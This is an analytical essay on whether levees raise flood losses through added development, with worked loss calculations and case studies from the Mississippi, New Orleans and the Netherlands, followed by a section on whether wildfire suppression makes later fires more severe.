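The timing fits their explanation, because the federal government began its flood insurance programme in 1968 and tightened it in 1973. But it also fits other explanations. The Army Corps built most of its levees before 1980, with a peak in the 1960s, and may have protected the most promising land first. Later levees may then have gone to places that were already full or unlikely to grow, with or without new laws. Comparing places with strict and loose rules in the same years would help separate the effect of the rules from the effect of where levees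 were built.

The levee effect was probably real and fairly large in the mid-twentieth century, when the United States built most of its federal levees. The evidence that a new American levee would have the same effect today is much weaker.

### A model of remembering and forgetting

In *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology*, Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues use a simple model to compare how floods and settlement affect each other in two imaginary societies on the same floodplain. The "green" society responds to floods only by settling less densely near the river. The "technological" society also builds levees and raises them after each flood.

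In both societies, people settle more densely when they have forgotten the last flood. Write D for population density on a scale from 0 to 1, and M for the memory of floods. With the values that Di Baldassarre and colleagues chose, density grows each year by

0.03 × (1 − D × (1 + 5M))

Growth stops when the outer bracket reaches zero, so density cannot rise above 1/(1 + 5M). If nobody remembers a flood, M is 0 and the floodplain can fill completely.

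A flood that reaches a height of W metres destroys a share of what is there:

F = 1 − e^(−W/10)

A flood lowers density by F × D, where F is the share destroyed and D is the density before the flood, and raises memory by the same amount. Memory then fades by about 6% a year, so it halves roughly every 12 years. For example, a 5-metre flood on a half-full floodplain destroys 39% of what is there and raises memory from 0 to about 0.2, which limits density to about 0.5. Without another flood, the limit rises to 0.82 after 25 years and 0.95 after 50.

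In the simulation, the technological society's levee keeps out any flood lower than its crest. Those floods do no damage, but they don't refresh people's memory of flooding either. The levee also raises flood levels by a fifth of its height, which makes matters slightly worse. The technological society suffers no damage between 1955 and 2045 and fills up its floodplain. A flood then overtops the levee in 2048 and causes a loss of about 70%. The green society floods much more often but never loses more than about 25% at once.

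The pattern holds when Di Baldassarre and colleagues change the parameters. When people forget more slowly, the technological society copes better, which suggests that reminding people of past floods could help. But the model can't be used to test whether the levee effect exists, because its equations already assume that people settle more densely as they forget. It also leaves out the ordinary reason for moving behind a levee, which is that the land is safer. And one loss of 70% after 90 dry years isn't obviously worse than repeated losses of 5% to 25%, especially if many more people lived and earned money on the floodplain in the meantime.

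Di Baldassarre and colleagues present the model as a way to explore plausible ideas, not as a forecast. They accept that real memory of floods is more complicated than in the model, since the media and politicians can keep a flood in people's minds or let them forget it.

### Do people who are flooded often suffer less?

If forgetting past floods makes new ones more harmful, recent experience should make them less so. Di Baldassarre and colleagues call this the adaptation effect. Their clearest example is the Meuse, which flooded parts of the Netherlands in 1993 and again in 1995. The two floods were similar in size, but the second did much less damage. They list similar pairs of floods on the Paraná in South America and in Mozambique.

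*Floodplains in the Anthropocene* (Mazzoleni, Mård and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey that helps to explain the Meuse case. People who lived close to the river's levees were unaware of any flood risk before 1993, but most of them saw the danger differently afterwards. By 1995 they had good reason to move their belongings upstairs in time.

These pairs are weaker evidence than they look. Di Baldassarre and colleagues chose them as examples of the effect, so we don't know how many second floods did as much damage as the first. A second flood also has less to destroy if people haven't yet replaced what they lost. And governments often improve warnings after a disaster, which can save lives and property even where residents have learned nothing.

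Ferdous and colleagues compared places along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh that had different levels of flood protection. Population density had grown faster over the decades where protection was better, as White's argument predicts. However, those places may also have had better jobs and roads, which would have attracted people even without a levee. Death rates in the 2017 flood were slightly higher in the better protected places, which fits the adaptation effect, but this finding rests on very few deaths.

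American households buy more flood insurance after a flood, or after seeing one in the media, but only for a short time, according to earlier studies reviewed in Vinnakota's *Essays in the Economics of Natural Disasters* (2024). Vinnakota's own analysis, written with Anna Ziff, found that the number of households with flood insurance fell by 16% after the arrival of a levee, once both the lower risk and the change in insurance rules had taken effect. A household may drop its insurance because it has forgotten the danger or because it has correctly noticed that the danger is smaller, so the fall doesn't by itself show that people became careless.

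Colten and Grismore describe how local memories of earlier floods did little to shape planning and development in Louisiana's Amite River basin. The basin had a severe flood in 1983. In a later flood, the river rose more than 1.5 metres above the 1983 peak at one gauge and flooded much of the lower basin.

### Leaving after a levee fails, and coming back

A levee failure should reverse the levee effect if people respond to the danger they see. Mazzoleni and colleagues cite research which found that Hurricane Katrina displaced more than a quarter of New Orleans's population, and that more than a third had not returned by 2013. They also cite a study of St Louis after the Mississippi flood of 1993, which found that the population of the flooded areas grew 50% to 80% more slowly between 1990 and 2000 than that of areas that had stayed dry. In the next decade, after repairs to the levees, the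 floodplain's population rose by 300%.

The St Louis figures come from *The failed-levee effect* by Collenteur and colleagues (2015), who saw the slowdown and later surge in the raw data but found no statistically significant relationship between flooding and population growth along that stretch of river. Across all US counties, they found that places with more flood damage grew faster. But a fast-growing county also has more property for a flood to damage, so this doesn't show that floods attract people.

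Worldwide, flood losses rarely seem to empty floodplains. Mazzoleni and colleagues compared flood deaths in 75 countries and economic losses in 55 during the 1990s with changes in floodplain population and buildings between 2000 and 2015. To allow for growth already under way, they compared each country's 2015 figures with a projection of its earlier trend. In most countries, both population and built-up area increased despite frequent losses. In low-income countries, floodplain population grew after periods with many flood deaths.

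This is hard to explain if people simply remember a flood and move away. Poorer people may have nowhere else to live, or may depend on the river for farming and fishing. But national totals are a crude measure, because people could leave the flooded valley while others settle in a different one. The totals also don't separate floodplains with levees from those without.

An earlier global study by Mård and colleagues, which Mazzoleni and colleagues summarise, did look at protection. After damaging floods, people tended to move further from the river in places with little protection, such as the lower Limpopo in Mozambique. Where protection was strong, settlement didn't change significantly, and people tended to reinforce their defences. This matches the two societies in Di Baldassarre's model. However, strongly protected places are often rich cities with expensive buildings and ports, which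 would be costly to abandon whether or not people remembered past floods.

People may also stay because they expect someone to repair the levee. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1977 that even if a government might prefer that nobody build on a floodplain, it will find it worthwhile to protect people if enough of them do. They argued that people who foresee this will build there before any levee exists.

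In Ouazad and Kahn's simulation of St Louis, a government that could commit to a long-term plan would build levees and then let them gradually decay, so that fewer people moved in. A government that could not commit would build a much larger system, and three to four times as many people would move into the floodplain. The size of that gap depends on the assumption that households look decades ahead and correctly predict what future governments will do. Real buyers probably look less far ahead, so the real difference may be smaller.

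## Do levees raise total flood losses?

Total flood losses can fall even as a floodplain fills with houses, if its levee makes floods rare enough. The break-even condition shows how much development can grow before losses rise above their earlier level.

### A levee in numbers

Suppose property worth $100 million stands on land with a 10% yearly chance of a flood that destroys 20% of it. The average loss is $2 million a year. A levee cuts the chance to 1%. Only the highest floods get in, and the water can collect behind the levee, so each flood now destroys 60% of the property. The average loss falls to $0.6 million a year.

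Property would have to grow more than 3.3-fold (2/0.6) before the average loss passed its old level. But a levee can also fail before the river reaches its top, for example when water seeps underneath and washes out the soil. If early failure adds a 0.5% yearly chance of a flood, the average loss rises to $0.9 million, and property would have to grow only about 2.2-fold to pass the old level.

| | Property ($ million) | Loss in one flood | Average yearly loss | Average yearly loss if the levee can fail early |
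|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 100 | 20 | 2.0 | – |
| Levee, no growth | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Levee, 2.2-fold growth | 222 | 133 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Levee, 3.3-fold growth | 333 | 200 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

If the levee never fails early, the last row has the same average loss as the first. But the town now loses $200 million about once a century instead of $20 million about once a decade. The town might reasonably think this is worse, since a family that can recover from losing a fifth of its property may not recover from losing most of it.

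The 0.5% chance of early failure is probably too high for a well-built levee. GAO's *Midwest Flood*, a report from the US Congress's audit office on the great flood of 1993, covers 181 Army Corps of Engineers levees. Of these, 145 kept the water out, 32 held until the river rose over them, and 4 let water in before that point. Early failures accounted for one flooded area in nine, compared with one flood in three in the example. At one in nine, property would have to grow almost threefold before the levee raised total losses. Levees that local districts build and maintain may do worse.

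We also have to leave out the growth that would have happened without the levee. Suppose property behind the levee quadruples to $400 million over forty years, but would have doubled to $200 million anyway. The average loss is now $2.4 million a year, a fifth more than before the levee. Without the levee, the $200 million of property would be losing $4 million a year, so the levee has cut losses by 40%. For the same reason, the rise in American flood losses that Gilbert White pointed to doesn't by itself show that levees raised them.

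Property behind the levee must therefore be worth 3.3 times what would have stood there without it. The measured effects on development are much smaller. Georgic and Klaiber found that construction was 50% faster, but even at that rate an established town would be only slightly larger after twenty years than it would have been without the levee. A levee could plausibly more than triple the property behind it only on land that would otherwise have stayed nearly empty.

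A town can't easily tell from experience whether its levee reduces total flood losses in the long run. A levee with a 1% yearly chance of overtopping has a 61% chance of not being overtopped in fifty years, so most such levees will look like complete successes over that period, while the rest will look like disasters.

### Large savings and a third of homes worse off

The Sny Island levees protect 459 square kilometres of farmland and small towns on the Illinois side of the Mississippi. In *Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA*, Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues (2016) simulated floods there with and without the levees. They modelled four sizes of flood, from one expected every 2 years to one expected every 400, as well as levee failures, according to *Behind the Levee*, a news article from the lead researcher's university, UC Davis.

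The levees prevented at least $51.1 million of damage a year. However, up to 31% of the homes, 22% of the commercial buildings and 8% of the farm buildings faced higher average losses with the levees than without them.

Both results can be true because the levees helped some places and harmed others. Most of the savings went to farming and to a few low-lying properties that would flood often without the levees. The losses fell on the margin of the floodplain, where the land is higher and small floods never reached. The levees raised flood levels by an average of 1.2 to 1.5 metres, so water that breaks through can reach places that would otherwise barely have flooded.

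Suppose only a 400-year flood can reach a $200,000 house, so a levee that stops smaller floods saves its owner nothing. Without the levee, the 400-year flood would be ankle-deep and destroy 5% of the house's value, an average loss of $25 a year. If the levee makes that flood a metre deeper and it destroys 40%, the average loss is $200 a year.

The buildings that were worse off lost a combined $562,500 a year, about 1% of the damage that the levees prevented. So the Sny levees clearly reduced total losses on their own side of the river, and the share of homes made worse off is a misleading measure of their overall effect. The result still matters to the people in those homes, who probably think that the levee protects them.

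All of this can happen without anyone becoming careless or moving house. The comparison covers the same buildings with and without levees, so it can't show how many of them were built because of the levees. If some were, the levees saved less than $51.1 million, because without them there would have been fewer buildings to flood.

### Pushing water onto the neighbours

The Sny levees also raised flood levels outside the area they protect. UC Davis reports that in the simulations the levees raised the water at Hannibal, Missouri, by up to 2.4 metres, and counts this harm in addition to the losses behind the levees.

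The effect is smaller, but still serious, if we count only the height that districts add to their levees beyond what the government allows. ProPublica's *New Model Shows Towns on the Wrong Side of an Illinois Levee* reports that the Army Corps surveyed 330 km of levees in the region and found 130 km of them 0.6 to 1.2 metres too high. The Corps then built a computer model of the river, which Jonathan Remo, one of Pinter's co-authors, ran for the environmental group American Rivers to compare the levees' actual heights with their authorised ones. In a flood like that of 1993, the extra height would keep almost 5 metres of water off some land behind the Sny, but would raise floodwater on the Missouri side by up to half a metre.

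A commissioner of the Sny district called the model "merely an educated guess" and said he trusted the river's flood history more. But that history can't show what the river would have done with lower levees. Remo says he left all the Corps' settings unchanged, which makes it harder to dismiss his result as the work of an environmental group.

A levee can send extra water onto its neighbours, and the added damage there can offset much of its benefit. The levee in the worked example saves $1.4 million a year before anyone builds behind it. Suppose an identical town on the opposite bank has no levee. If the first town's levee raises the second town's yearly chance of a flood from 10% to 17%, the second town's average yearly loss rises by $1.4 million and the two towns together gain nothing. If the chance rises only to 12%, they keep about 70% of the saving.

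The neighbours may respond with levees of their own. In 1993 the Mississippi came within 69 cm of the top of Hannibal's new flood wall, which engineers had designed to stand at least 1.5 metres above the most extreme floods. The Corps hurriedly added almost a metre, and a former mayor now wants the wall higher still to keep up with the surrounding levees. In St. Louis Public Radio's *How Overbuilt Levees Are Raising Flood Risks in Northeast Missouri* (2018), the head of an association of levee districts calls for levees and other defences along the whole upper river. If everyone raised their levees together, the river would run higher between them, so each town would get less protection for its money.

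Levees can also make floods worse a long way downstream. Auerswald and colleagues explain that engineers usually straighten a river when they build levees along it, and the faster flow raises the flood peak further down. A single levee may add little to the peak, but the effects of many accumulate.

In the 2025 version of their study of home values, Bradt and Aldy estimate that levees lower the value of nearby unprotected homes by 1% to 5%, and they say this loss falls more heavily on poorer people.

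The most blatant case of protecting one place by flooding another happened in 1927, when a Mississippi flood threatened New Orleans. Kates and colleagues describe how state and federal authorities dynamited a levee downriver to lower the water at the city, flooding the residents of St. Bernard Parish.

### New Orleans and the safe development paradox

For most of its history, New Orleans built its levees in response to the last flood, and at one stage the rule was to build them 30 cm above the latest high water. Kates and colleagues count 27 river or hurricane disasters in the city's 288 years, and after each one the city rebuilt and often expanded.

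After Hurricane Betsy displaced more than 300,000 people in 1965, the federal government paid for a much larger levee system. Beatley (2009), in *New Orleans, Louisiana, and Resilience after Katrina*, quotes Burby's finding that protecting existing development supplied only 21% of the benefits needed to justify the project. The other 79% came from new development, although each new house also added to what a flood could destroy.

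Burby's safe development paradox is that protecting a hazardous area can increase losses by encouraging people to build there. Federal levees made the wetlands around New Orleans fit to build on, and federal flood insurance made it less risky to own a house there. Local officials had little reason to object, because the area got the growth while taxpayers elsewhere paid for much of the protection. Burby's local government paradox is that local officials do too little about hazards even though their own residents suffer most in a disaster. The city's last plan before Katrina did not mention the flood hazard.

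Outsiders also paid for much of the recovery. Kates and colleagues estimate that Katrina cost Orleans Parish (the city of New Orleans) $40 to $50 billion, of which $16 to $20 billion was emergency assistance. A council that expects help on that scale has less reason to turn developers away. This moral hazard adds to any response to the levees themselves.

Population growth in New Orleans can't explain the size of the Katrina disaster. The city's population fell from 627,000 in 1965 to about 437,000 just before the storm, according to the National Research Council's *Increasing National Resilience to Hazards and Disasters* (2011). Families who could afford it had moved to new suburbs on drained land, and poorer residents mostly stayed in the low-lying parts of the old city. By 2005, half the remaining population lived below sea level. So the levees spread houses over more low ground even as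 the city lost people.

The case clearly shows that levees can make a disaster bigger, but not that they raised total losses. Katrina's cost to Orleans Parish comes to about $1 billion a year when spread over the forty years between Betsy and Katrina. To tell whether the city would have lost less without the levees, we would need to know how much damage smaller storms would have done and where the people in the new suburbs would have lived. Burby's claim concerns only the potential for catastrophe.

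Nicholas Pinter, who led the Sny study, told UC Davis that a levee makes sense if it protects people and buildings that are concentrated, valuable and already there. This rule would have counted against the plan for New Orleans. Downtown Sacramento meets it, but nearby Natomas, a floodplain that was largely undeveloped until its levee attracted builders, does not. In terms of the worked example, the rule favours places where a levee prevents large losses from the start and there is little room for new development.

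The government rebuilt the New Orleans defences after Katrina for $18.2 billion. The Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority's *A Coastwide Risk Reduction Hindcast* (2025) simulates storms with and without Louisiana's investments since 2005. It estimates that the New Orleans system prevents $6.1 to $7.8 billion of damage a year, between 4 and 10 times its cost. Across the coast, the investments cut expected damage by about 60%, so property would have to grow 2.5-fold to cancel the benefit.

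The state agency that helped build the defences commissioned this study, so its results call for some caution. By its estimate, the new system prevented up to $165 billion of damage in Hurricane Isaac alone, in 2012. Katrina did about that much damage, so the upper figure seems to depend on the old levees failing catastrophically again. The scenario without investment also changes the levees and the coast but apparently not where people live. Fewer people would probably have returned to a city with broken levees, so there would have been less to flood. Even if the true benefit were half the estimate, the system would still be worth at least twice its cost.

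### How a levee ends the duty to buy insurance

American flood maps mark the land that a 100-year flood would cover as a high-risk zone. Owners there must buy flood insurance if they have a mortgage from a federally regulated lender. According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Levees Within the National Flood Insurance Program*, if FEMA accredits a levee as able to keep out the 100-year flood, the land behind it leaves the high-risk zone and the owners no longer have to buy the insurance.

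The Congressional Research Service's *Nonfederal Levee Safety* (2023) adds that premiums fall for buildings that leave the zone because of a levee. The owner must have the levee certified before FEMA will accredit it. FEMA used to draw its maps as if a levee that just missed the standard didn't exist. It later announced that it would instead model the protection such levees do provide.

The remaining risk can still be large, since a 1% chance of flooding each year adds up to a 26% chance over a 30-year mortgage. In *Be an Informed Resource*, its advice to estate agents and lenders, FEMA encourages owners behind levees to consider insurance because the hazard is "just reduced, not removed", and says that lenders can still require it. But Vinnakota and Ziff found that the number of insured households falls after a levee is built.

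Ending the duty to buy flood insurance can raise total losses only by changing what people build, since insurance doesn't keep water out of a house. It could do so by making land behind levees look cheaper than it is. At the risk in the worked example, a $300,000 house loses an average of $1,800 a year to flooding. An owner who has to pay a premium of about that size knows the cost, but one who doesn't may never think about it. The maps also determine where new houses must stand above the 100-year flood level. Once a levee is accredited, builders can put houses on the ground, which makes them more vulnerable if the levee fails.

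### The Dutch counterexample

The Netherlands has combined dense settlement with very high flood protection for decades. After a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people there in 1953, the government required dikes on the most populous stretch of coast to withstand water levels with a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring in any year. American levees are accredited against a flood with a 1-in-100 yearly chance. Since 2017, Dutch law has aimed to limit the yearly chance of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 for everyone behind a dike by 2050, with stricter standards where a breach would kill many people or do great damage.

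A levee at the 1-in-10,000 standard would cut the average loss in the worked example from $2 million a year to $6,000. The value of the property behind it would have to grow more than 300-fold to bring the average loss back to $2 million, which is hard to imagine anywhere. So a country can let people settle densely behind its levees and still lose far less to floods than it would without them.

This works only if the dikes rarely fail before the water reaches the top. If the same levee had a 0.5% yearly chance of failing this way, the average loss would be about $306,000, and 6.5-fold growth would cancel the benefit. Raising the levee further would then be almost useless. The 2017 standards account for this by limiting the chance of a flood from any kind of failure, whereas the old ones set the water level a dike had to withstand.

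Dutch people do respond to protection. *The safe development paradox* (Haer, Husby and colleagues, 2020) uses estimates from an earlier study that compared Dutch municipalities with and without improved protection between 1960 and 2000. In most years, the population of the protected ones grew faster by roughly half a percentage point to one point. If that continued for forty years, a municipality would have about 30% more people than it would have had without the improved protection. The paper also notes that households behind the dikes know little about flood risk and take few precautions, while those outside often raise their houses. The levee effect is therefore real in the Netherlands but tiny compared with the fall in the chance of a flood.

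The Netherlands' record since 1953 is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the chance of a disastrous breach were 1 in 1,000 a year, the country would have a 93% chance of going seventy years without one. The case for the dikes therefore rests mostly on engineers' calculations of how often the dikes would fail. It also depends on the government continuing to pay for them, which it can hardly stop doing with so many people living below sea level.

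### Projections for the European Union

Haer and colleagues simulated floods, governments and households across the European Union up to 2050 to estimate what would happen if other European governments acted more like the Dutch one. In one version of their computer model, governments consider raising their dikes only after a flood. In the other, they review them every six years and raise them whenever the benefits exceed the costs.

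In the model, people move towards better-protected areas at rates based on the Dutch estimates. Households can make their homes more resistant to floods, but they overestimate the danger just after a flood and underestimate it when none has come for a while. The model therefore includes both added exposure and declining preparedness.

With high emissions and fast economic growth, flood damage to homes in 2050 would average about €10 billion a year if governments wait for floods before acting, and €4.5 billion if they act ahead of them. If governments act early, 76 million people would be on floodplains, compared with 66 million in standard projections. Even so, accounting for how people respond to protection makes little difference to average yearly damage.

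Rare floods do more damage when governments act early. Damage per square kilometre rises by an average of 4% for a 100-year flood and 9% for a 1,000-year flood, mainly because the share of households that protect their homes falls from 39% to 36%. The extra damage from a 1,000-year flood in every region adds up to €84 billion, but these floods wouldn't all happen at once. Multiplied by the 1-in-1,000 chance, the extra damage is about €84 million a year, compared with a saving of €5.5 billion from acting early. The yearly averages already include these rare floods, which barely affect them.

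The model's weakest point is that it applies Dutch population figures to the whole of Europe, although Haer and colleagues got similar results when they doubled or halved the effect. The model also covers only direct damage to homes, so it may understate the cost of the worst floods. Haer and colleagues cite a study of Rotterdam's harbour in which lost business from an extreme flood could exceed the direct damage. The comparison also counts no damage from floods smaller than a dike's design standard, so it leaves out the damage when dikes fail early. If poorer regions built higher dikes and then neglected them, they could attract more people without getting the protection that the model assumes.

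## Does putting out wildfires make later fires worse?

Putting out wildfires can make the hazard itself bigger even if nobody moves house or becomes less careful, whereas levees add to flood losses partly by changing where people live. A fire on the floor of a dry forest burns up fallen needles, dead branches and small trees. If firefighters put it out, that fuel stays and more collects on top, which makes a later fire harder to stop, an effect called the suppression paradox.

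Firefighters stop nearly all fires while they are small. The remaining fires would have to become worse to cancel that benefit, and how much worse depends on which fires firefighters stop.

### From the 1910 fires to "full suppression"

In 1910, exceptional winds drove fires across 12,000 square kilometres of Idaho and Montana in two days. The fires killed at least 85 people and destroyed five towns, according to KPBS's *What is the 10 a.m. rule?* (2026). The government responded by aggressively suppressing fires. In 1935 the US Forest Service, which manages the national forests, adopted its "10 a.m. policy", according to Colorado Politics' *Firefighters’ deaths prompt debate over 100% suppression wildfire strategy* (2026). The policy required crews to put out every new fire by 10 a.m. the morning after it was reported.

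By the 1960s, researchers had begun to notice that fuel was building up in forests. The Forest Service relaxed the rule in 1971 and dropped it in 1978. In the following decades, federal managers could let some fires that didn't threaten a town burn under supervision.

Federal policy has since moved back toward suppression. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, President Trump ordered a faster response to wildfires. The U.S. Forest Service's *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026) puts "every unplanned ignition" on its land under a full suppression strategy. Scripps News' *'Full suppression'* (2026) calls this a sharp reversal of a decades-long trend. Some discretion seems to remain, since Brian Fennessy, who heads the new U.S. Wildland Fire Service, argues in Richards (2026), *Trump’s fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*, that firefighters and not land agencies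 should decide when a fire may burn.

David Calkin, a Forest Service scientist quoted by KPBS, puts the success rate of suppression at 95% to 98%. The agency's chief told Congress in *Statement of Tom Schultz* (2026) that more fires started on national forests in 2025 than in any year since 2016, but the area burned was nearly half the ten-year average. In 2026, under the same strategy, fires had burned about 36,000 square kilometres across the country by late October, the most for that time of year in at least a decade, according to KJZZ's *2026 wildfire season cost 20 lives and hundreds of homes* (2026). Neither year shows whether suppression makes later fires worse, because fuel builds up over decades and a dry winter made 2026 much harder.

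### How a dry forest fills with fuel

The Jemez Mountains of New Mexico have the most densely sampled record of past fires in North America. A low fire that wounds a tree without killing it leaves a scar, which researchers can date by counting and matching tree rings. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to compare modern fires with older ones.

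Before 1900, lightning and Indigenous people often started fires in these mountains. The fires stayed near the ground, where they burned grass and dead wood and killed young trees. Old ponderosa pines survived because they have thick bark and no low branches. This left large, widely spaced trees with grass between them. Later fires could spread through the grass but rarely climbed into the treetops.

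The fires stopped around 1900. The railway had reached New Mexico in 1879, and the millions of sheep and cattle that followed ate the grass that had carried the flames. Indigenous burning largely ended, and later firefighters put out the fires that lightning started. Loggers also removed many of the large trees that could withstand fire. Seedlings that a fire would once have killed grew into thickets, and dead wood piled up beneath them.

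In a thicket, flames climb through the low branches of young trees into the tops of the old ones, and a strong wind can then drive the fire from one treetop to the next. Such a crown fire is too intense for crews to stop, and it kills old trees that have survived many low fires. Seeds from surviving pines seldom travel more than about 100 metres, so the middle of a large burned patch may stay treeless for decades or centuries. Shrubs and grass take over, and further fires can kill any young pines that appear.

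Firefighting was only one cause of the build-up of fuel. The last year of widespread fire in the Jemez Mountains was 1899, eleven years before the 1910 fires that led to the national suppression policy. Grazing probably explains the early absence of fire, though suppression helped to keep fire out for most of the twentieth century. Wion and colleagues use the broader term "fire exclusion" to cover all these causes.

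### Counting the missing fires

A fire deficit is how much less fire occurred than the old pattern would have produced. Wion and colleagues studied fire scars on 1,240 trees at 110 sites across 2,400 square kilometres. They counted a large fire year whenever at least a tenth of the sites had scars from a fire that year. There were 102 such years between 1508 and 1899, typically three years apart and never more than 12. The next significant fire after 1899 came in 1977. They estimate that the mountains missed about 20 large fires in between.

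Recent fires have not closed the gap with the old pattern. Since 1995 they have burned about 43% of the landscape, and about a third of that land has burned more than once. Under the old pattern, the same thirty years would have had about ten large fires, each reaching at least a tenth of the sites, enough to burn the average site at least once.

But the recent fires have been far more severe, killing nearly all the trees on about a quarter of the landscape. To find out whether this had happened before, Wion and colleagues placed patches of severe fire of modern size at random on a map, hundreds of times. Every arrangement would have destroyed some of the sites where scarred trees had survived for centuries, and the average loss was 38% of them. They concluded that no earlier thirty-year period since 1500 had as much severe fire.

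This test is subject to survivorship bias. If a fire in 1600 killed every tree at a site, nobody can sample those trees today, so the sites in the record are the ones that severe fires missed. Even so, fires as large as modern ones should have left large gaps in such a dense record. The old patches of severe fire that researchers have found there were generally smaller than 3 square kilometres. The conclusion that severe fire has increased enormously seems safe, even if the calculated probability overstates how certain it is.

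The deficit extends well beyond New Mexico. Parks and colleagues (2025), in *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests despite recent increases in area burned*, compared more than 1,800 fire-scar sites with maps of fires from 1984 to 2022. Even in 2020, a record year by modern standards, fires reached only 6% of the sites, about the average for a year before 1880. In 1748, fires reached 29%. These figures don't describe every kind of forest, because fire scars come mostly from forests that burned often and mildly.

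A related deficit exists around towns in Canada's boreal forest, the belt of conifers across the north of the country. *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities* measured how much of the forest near each community had burned in the past thirty years. In most regions, a smaller share had burned near communities than in the region as a whole. About three quarters of communities had recently burned forest on at most a tenth of the surrounding land. Older boreal forest generally burns more readily than young forest, so keeping fire away from a town has probably protected it for years while leaving more flammable forest nearby.

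### Why the fires that escape are the worst ones

Putting out fires can make the average fire more severe even if fuel never builds up. Firefighters can usually stop a slow fire on a cool, damp day, but not a crown fire in a gale. Most of the land that still burns therefore burns in extreme fires. Kreider and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this the suppression bias.

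Suppose 100 fires start in a region. If nobody fought them, 90 mild fires would burn 1 square kilometre each, a tenth of it severely, and 10 extreme fires would burn 10 square kilometres each, 60% of it severely. Here is what different outcomes would look like:

| | Area burned (km²) | Area burned severely (km²) | Share burned severely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firefighting | 190 | 69 | 36% |
| Firefighters stop all the mild fires | 100 | 60 | 60% |
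| They also stop half the extreme fires | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| They stop only the mild fires, and fuel build-up makes the rest 20% larger | 120 | 72 | 60% |

In the second row, the share of the burned area that burns severely rises from 36% to 60%, but the severely burned area falls. Each extreme fire is just as bad as before. The suppression bias alone therefore can't increase the area that burns severely, although it does remove mild fires that would have been good for the forest.

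Fuel build-up can increase severe burning, as the last row shows. Firefighters in this example stop 90% of fires, yet the remaining fires need to become only 15% larger to cancel the reduction in severe burning, because the mild fires would have done little severe damage anyway. A success rate of 95% to 98% is therefore a poor measure of how much harm firefighters prevent. If firefighters in the example also stopped half the extreme fires, the remaining fires would have to become 2.3 times as large before severe burning passed its old level.

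### Kreider's simulated fires

Kreider and colleagues used a simulation because there are almost no landscapes without firefighting to compare against. Each simulated fire started on a random day in a 150-day season, had its own sequence of wind and moisture, and spread only on days when the fuel was dry enough. They ran each fire under each of five rules for fighting it.

Under one rule, nobody fought the fire. Under the moderate, high and maximum rules, crews reached it after four, two and one hours respectively. They were more likely to fail if the fire was already large or intense. If it escaped, they could slow its mild parts much more than its intense parts. Under the last rule, which Kreider and colleagues call progressive suppression, crews made no early attack. They let mild fire spread and worked hardest against more intense fire, up to the intensity at which no crew could stop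 it.

They simulated every fire at 25 levels of dryness with fuel held constant, then at 25 levels of fuel with dryness held constant. With 1,000 fires, five rules and 40 repetitions, each set came to 5 million simulated fires. The levels covered the equivalent of 240 years of change in fuel, or in the climate under an assumption of high greenhouse-gas emissions.

Under maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned severely was more than twice as high as with no suppression, and average severity was about 0.2 higher on a scale from 0 to 3. Without suppression, it took 102 years of a drying climate, or about 102 years of fuel build-up, to raise average severity by the same amount. Progressive suppression made fires slightly milder than no suppression.

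Burned area also grew faster under maximum suppression:

| | No suppression | Maximum suppression | Progressive suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 | 14 | 44 |
| Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up | 94 | 19 | 133 |

Kreider and colleagues accept that suppression still reduces the total area burned. The burned area under maximum suppression doubles quickly because it starts very low. As conditions get worse, more fires become too intense to stop, so the burned area catches up with what would have burned without suppression. It can't exceed that amount in this model, because a fire that crews are fighting spreads only a fraction of the distance each day that it otherwise would.

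The earlier paper *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* simulated fires in a Mediterranean landscape. Its strongest form of active firefighting reduced burned area by up to 89%, and by about as much in a worse climate. Fighting fires only when an opportunity arose reduced it by about 10%. These results are compatible with Kreider's, because firefighting can greatly reduce how much land burns while the remaining area burns more severely.

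A simulation can isolate the effect of firefighting, which historical records can't, by giving each fire the same weather and fuel under every firefighting rule. But it can't show that the effect is as large in a real forest. The direction of the result follows almost directly from the assumption that mild fires are easier to stop, which is hard to dispute, while its size depends on less certain modeling choices.

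The simulated forest has no rivers, rock or recently burned ground, so a fire that nobody fights can keep going for as long as the weather allows. With no suppression, the largest 1% of fires accounted for only 4% of the burned area, which seems far too even for a real landscape. Under maximum suppression they accounted for 91%, close to the 98% in American records. This match is reassuring about how the model treats firefighting, but not about its simulation of fires without suppression, on which the comparison depends.

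The comparison with fuel also probably understates fuel's effect. Kreider and colleagues based the rate of build-up on dead wood, but in a dry forest, the young trees that carry flames into the treetops may matter more. The model also leaves out the suppression paradox, because no simulated fire affects any later one. Including it would make suppression look worse.

The simulation also assumes that crews never run short of people. CBS News' *Firefighters struggle with staffing, equipment shortages amid record wildfire season* describes crews in Spokane, Washington, in August 2026, who waited for fire engines that never came while houses burned. The simulation covers part of this problem by assuming that firefighters achieve almost nothing in the most extreme conditions, but it may overestimate what they achieve when many ordinary fires burn at once.

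### Forests and shrublands where the paradox fails

The paradox applies only where fires used to be frequent and mild. High-elevation spruce and fir forests naturally burn at long intervals, and the fires kill most of the trees. Wion and colleagues say severe fire is normal in these forests, as well as in lodgepole pine forests and some dry woodlands of pinyon pine and juniper. Many lodgepole pines have cones that open in the heat and reseed the ground. If fires naturally come every century or two, a few decades of firefighting can't have added much fuel.

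Much of Yellowstone's forest would probably have burned severely in 1988 even if nobody had ever put out a fire there. The park's forests are mostly lodgepole pine, and that summer was extremely dry and windy. The 1988 fires are still a popular example of suppression making later fires worse. KPBS quotes the writer Timothy Egan, who blames them partly on dead timber that suppression had left standing.

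Researchers also dispute how mild the old fires were in drier forests. *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes* argues that many ponderosa pine and mixed-conifer forests had a good deal of severe fire before the twentieth century. If so, part of today's severe burning there is a return to normal. The Jemez record is strong evidence against this view for one landscape, but it can't settle the question for all of western North America.

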